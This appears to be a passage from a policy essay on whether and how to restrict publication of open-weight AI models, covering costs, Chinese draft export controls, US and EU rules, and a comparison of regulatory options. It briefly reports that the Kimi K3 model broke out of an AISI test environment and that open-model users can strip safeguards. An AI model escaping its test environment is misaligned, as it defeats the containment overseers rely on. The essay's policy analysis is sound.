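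Researchers also need model weights for some safety work, including part of what AISI's own Model Transparency team does. Hosting a model privately keeps data in-house and protects users from losing access to the model, which foreign governments worried about after the June order against Anthropic. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that American AI companies would also be hurt if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

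Lower prices are the easiest benefit of open publication to measure. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, about 45 times less than Opus 4.5. But low prices also help attackers. One long simulated attack with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

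Many customers have already switched to Chinese models. In mid-2026 those models handled roughly 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many companies' models, according to National Law Review. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the share among all users is presumably lower.

Some critics think this competition does harm. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who criticised the June order and now works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in new frontier models. If they come to dominate, he expects the state to end up providing AI as public infrastructure. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and wants a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Ball's argument about investment is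 plausible, because a company that competes with free weights has less profit to spend on its next model. But it raises a concern about innovation, not misuse, and his employer sells closed models.

### The dispute over restriction

An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model and often cannot afford to depend on expensive proprietary ones, so they will build on open models. If the United States shuts down its own, the article argues, they will use Chinese ones, and China's progress will not slow. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, explains why this might matter even though the models are free. She compares China's approach to the telecom company Huawei's strategy of making customers dependent, with China giving away the weights and selling everything around them. Customers are less dependent than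 they would be with a hosted model, since nobody can withdraw a file they already have, but they still need a supplier for the next version.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for open models from inside the industry in July 2024. He argued that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power could use them to hold off smaller bad actors. He also thought that closing American models would not keep them from rival states, which would steal them. This last argument is strong for states but applies much less to criminals, who cannot steal a well-guarded model but can download a published one. Meta's own practice has also changed, and Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through an API.

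The writer Anton Leicht expects governments to take control of powerful AI whatever anyone thinks of it. He argues in *Locked Down* that states have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence, and that AI is easier to control than most because it depends on chips, large data centres and government goodwill. Open models are the first hard case, because their users can remove the safeguards. The government let Fable 5 return because Anthropic could show that its filters blocked dangerous requests, and nobody can give that assurance for an open model.

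Leicht calls his attitude "optimistic fatalism". He thinks the security risks are real, but fears that a lockdown run by intelligence agencies or political appointees would entrench their power. He wants to divide that power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. This is sensible advice even if his forecast is wrong. The forecast seems too confident about open models, because an American lockdown could restrict weights that a Chinese company had published only through the chips that run them.

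If export controls apply to chips, Khawam's case for them is compatible with fairly free publication. A government could leave the model file unrestricted and, by restricting chips, make it harder for a hostile organisation to train its own version or run thousands of copies. A second article in Just Security explains why controls on the models themselves would be a poor substitute. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about domestic misuse.

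Other writers want to make publication conditional. A Tech Policy Press article describes an industry campaign against export controls and other restrictions that American officials had suggested for Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. The article agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but says this does not exempt open models from duties to reduce risk, because even their ordinary use poses foreseeable dangers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise rejects a simple choice between open and closed. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the same writers, proposes better technical safeguards, new standards and preparation by society at large. Papadatos says more bluntly that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

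An American law requiring permission to publish would face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. For other kinds of speech, American courts have generally wanted clear criteria, a short deadline for decisions and quick access to a judge. The June order against Anthropic included none of these.

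A useful way to judge such proposals comes from a debate about a different risk. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, were writing about AI systems that automate AI research, and wanted policies that would be worth having even if the danger proved small. A policy should:

1. target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI abilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
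3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risk never appears;
4. avoid putting more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage; and
5. avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

Open publication fits the first criterion unusually well because it cannot be undone, but only some published models could do serious harm. The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet as long as developers elsewhere remain free to publish.

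### Chinese, American and European policy

China supplies most of the leading open-weight models, so its decisions matter more here than anyone else's. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

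- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters; or
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

(News accounts differ on whether the model must also have learned from data that China classes as important.)

No Chinese model released by 20 October had met the first condition, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing required. Four, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The third condition is so vague that it could cover many more, because rankings disagree and a model might qualify on one narrow measure.

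The draft still leaves considerable room for open publication. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source development to exporters who register, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state-media outlet Global Times. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and APIs without a licence. The June order in the United States did almost the reverse by restricting the use of hosted models. The Chinese approach follows the difference in risk more closely, because a provider can cut off access to a hosted model but cannot take back a model file it has released.

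Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the government considers the draft. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Consultation closed on 15 November, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still treats the changes as a proposal in its 3 December summary, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so.

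The ministry's stated reason is safety, including the danger that non-state attackers could use AI against critical infrastructure. The draft would ban all exports of certain tools that write and disguise malicious code. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Both motives are reasons to restrict exports, but they would lead to different decisions about a model that was commercially valuable but harmless, or dangerous but already outdated.

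Chinese developers have begun to change their models before any rule requires it. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking skills, and that Alibaba launched its latest Qwen model without releasing its weights. CrowdStrike had found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 had broken out of one of AISI's test environments. If this restraint lasts, it could lengthen the lag in hacking skills more than any American law could. The draft may have the opposite effect for a while because, as ChinaTalk notes, companies have an incentive to publish large models before the final version comes into force.

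US policy encourages American open models while officials consider action against Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation after the release of Kimi K3, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary testing programme reportedly does not cover open models so far. If so, the programme leaves out the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

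The European Union also promotes open AI, but its AI Act requires evaluation of models with systemic risk even when their weights are open, so Europe comes closest to requiring tests before publication. The weakness of this rule is its threshold of 10^25 training operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24, so both fall below the threshold, although the Commission could designate them individually as posing systemic risk.

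### Comparing the options

| Option | Risk reduced | Main cost | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None directly, though defenders get the same tools as attackers | A mistaken release is permanent | Nothing to enforce |
| Staged release, hosted first | Gives warning and time for repairs | Researchers and small companies wait some months | Good for domestic developers; none for foreign ones |
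| Tests before publication | Keeps back models above a fixed level of danger, if the tests detect it | Testing expenses and a few weeks' delay | Fairly good at home, if officials can test models themselves |
| Limits on hosting | Reduces misuse by people who cannot run a large model themselves | Honest customers lose cheap access | Good for large cloud companies; poor for private servers |
| Ban above a threshold | Prevents all lawful domestic releases above it | Lost research, privacy and competition; foreign models gain users | Good for known domestic developers; depends on other countries for any lasting effect |

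Having no rule is defensible for most models, since most add little to the harm people could already do. For the few that might add more, having no rule means relying on each developer to notice the danger and give up the publicity of publishing. A careful developer also gains nothing by holding back if a less careful one publishes first.

Staged release and testing work better together than separately. A developer could offer the model on its own servers for a few months while outsiders tested a version without safeguards and defenders fixed the flaws the model found. A month of testing would lengthen a lag of four to seven months by 14% to 25%, a modest setback for research and probably a tolerable one for competition. But if officials could prolong the tests indefinitely, the requirement would amount to a ban. The law would therefore need a deadline for testing and a fixed level of danger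 above which the developer may not publish.

Limits on hosting deserve more attention than they get. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up a terabyte, so it needs at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold it. Few hobbyists have these, and most users would rent access from a cloud company that could check customers, run filters or refuse to host the model. A capable criminal group could still buy or rent the hardware itself. The advantage is also temporary. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models within a year. If that still holds, hosting limits would mainly help during the months between a model's publication and the arrival of an equally capable small one.

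The threshold for a ban would be hard to set, even though a ban looks like the simplest option. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed every Chinese open-weight model up to October 2026, including those that led AISI's hacking tests. A limit on parameters would give developers a reason to stay just below it. A threshold based on tested abilities would avoid both problems, but it would make the ban hard to distinguish from a requirement to test models before publication.

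Tests limited to the most capable models do best by Fist and colleagues' criteria. They target an irreversible step, leave existing models alone, and produce results that are useful to defenders even when the model is safe enough to publish. They still put cautious countries at some disadvantage, and a regulator could abuse the power to refuse publication. A ban by one country does worse on both counts. A ban would become much more attractive if the United States and China adopted the same ceiling. China's draft gives the two governments something specific to discuss, although an exemption for open-source exports would have to be narrower than the one Beijing has promised.

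Foreign developers can ignore a domestic testing rule, but a government doesn't need their permission to test the models they publish. AISI and CAISI have tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 this way. When such a test finds a serious new ability, officials can't recall the weights, but they can tell software makers, hospitals and utilities what the model can do. They can also ask hosting companies to wait to offer the model until the most urgent repairs are in place.
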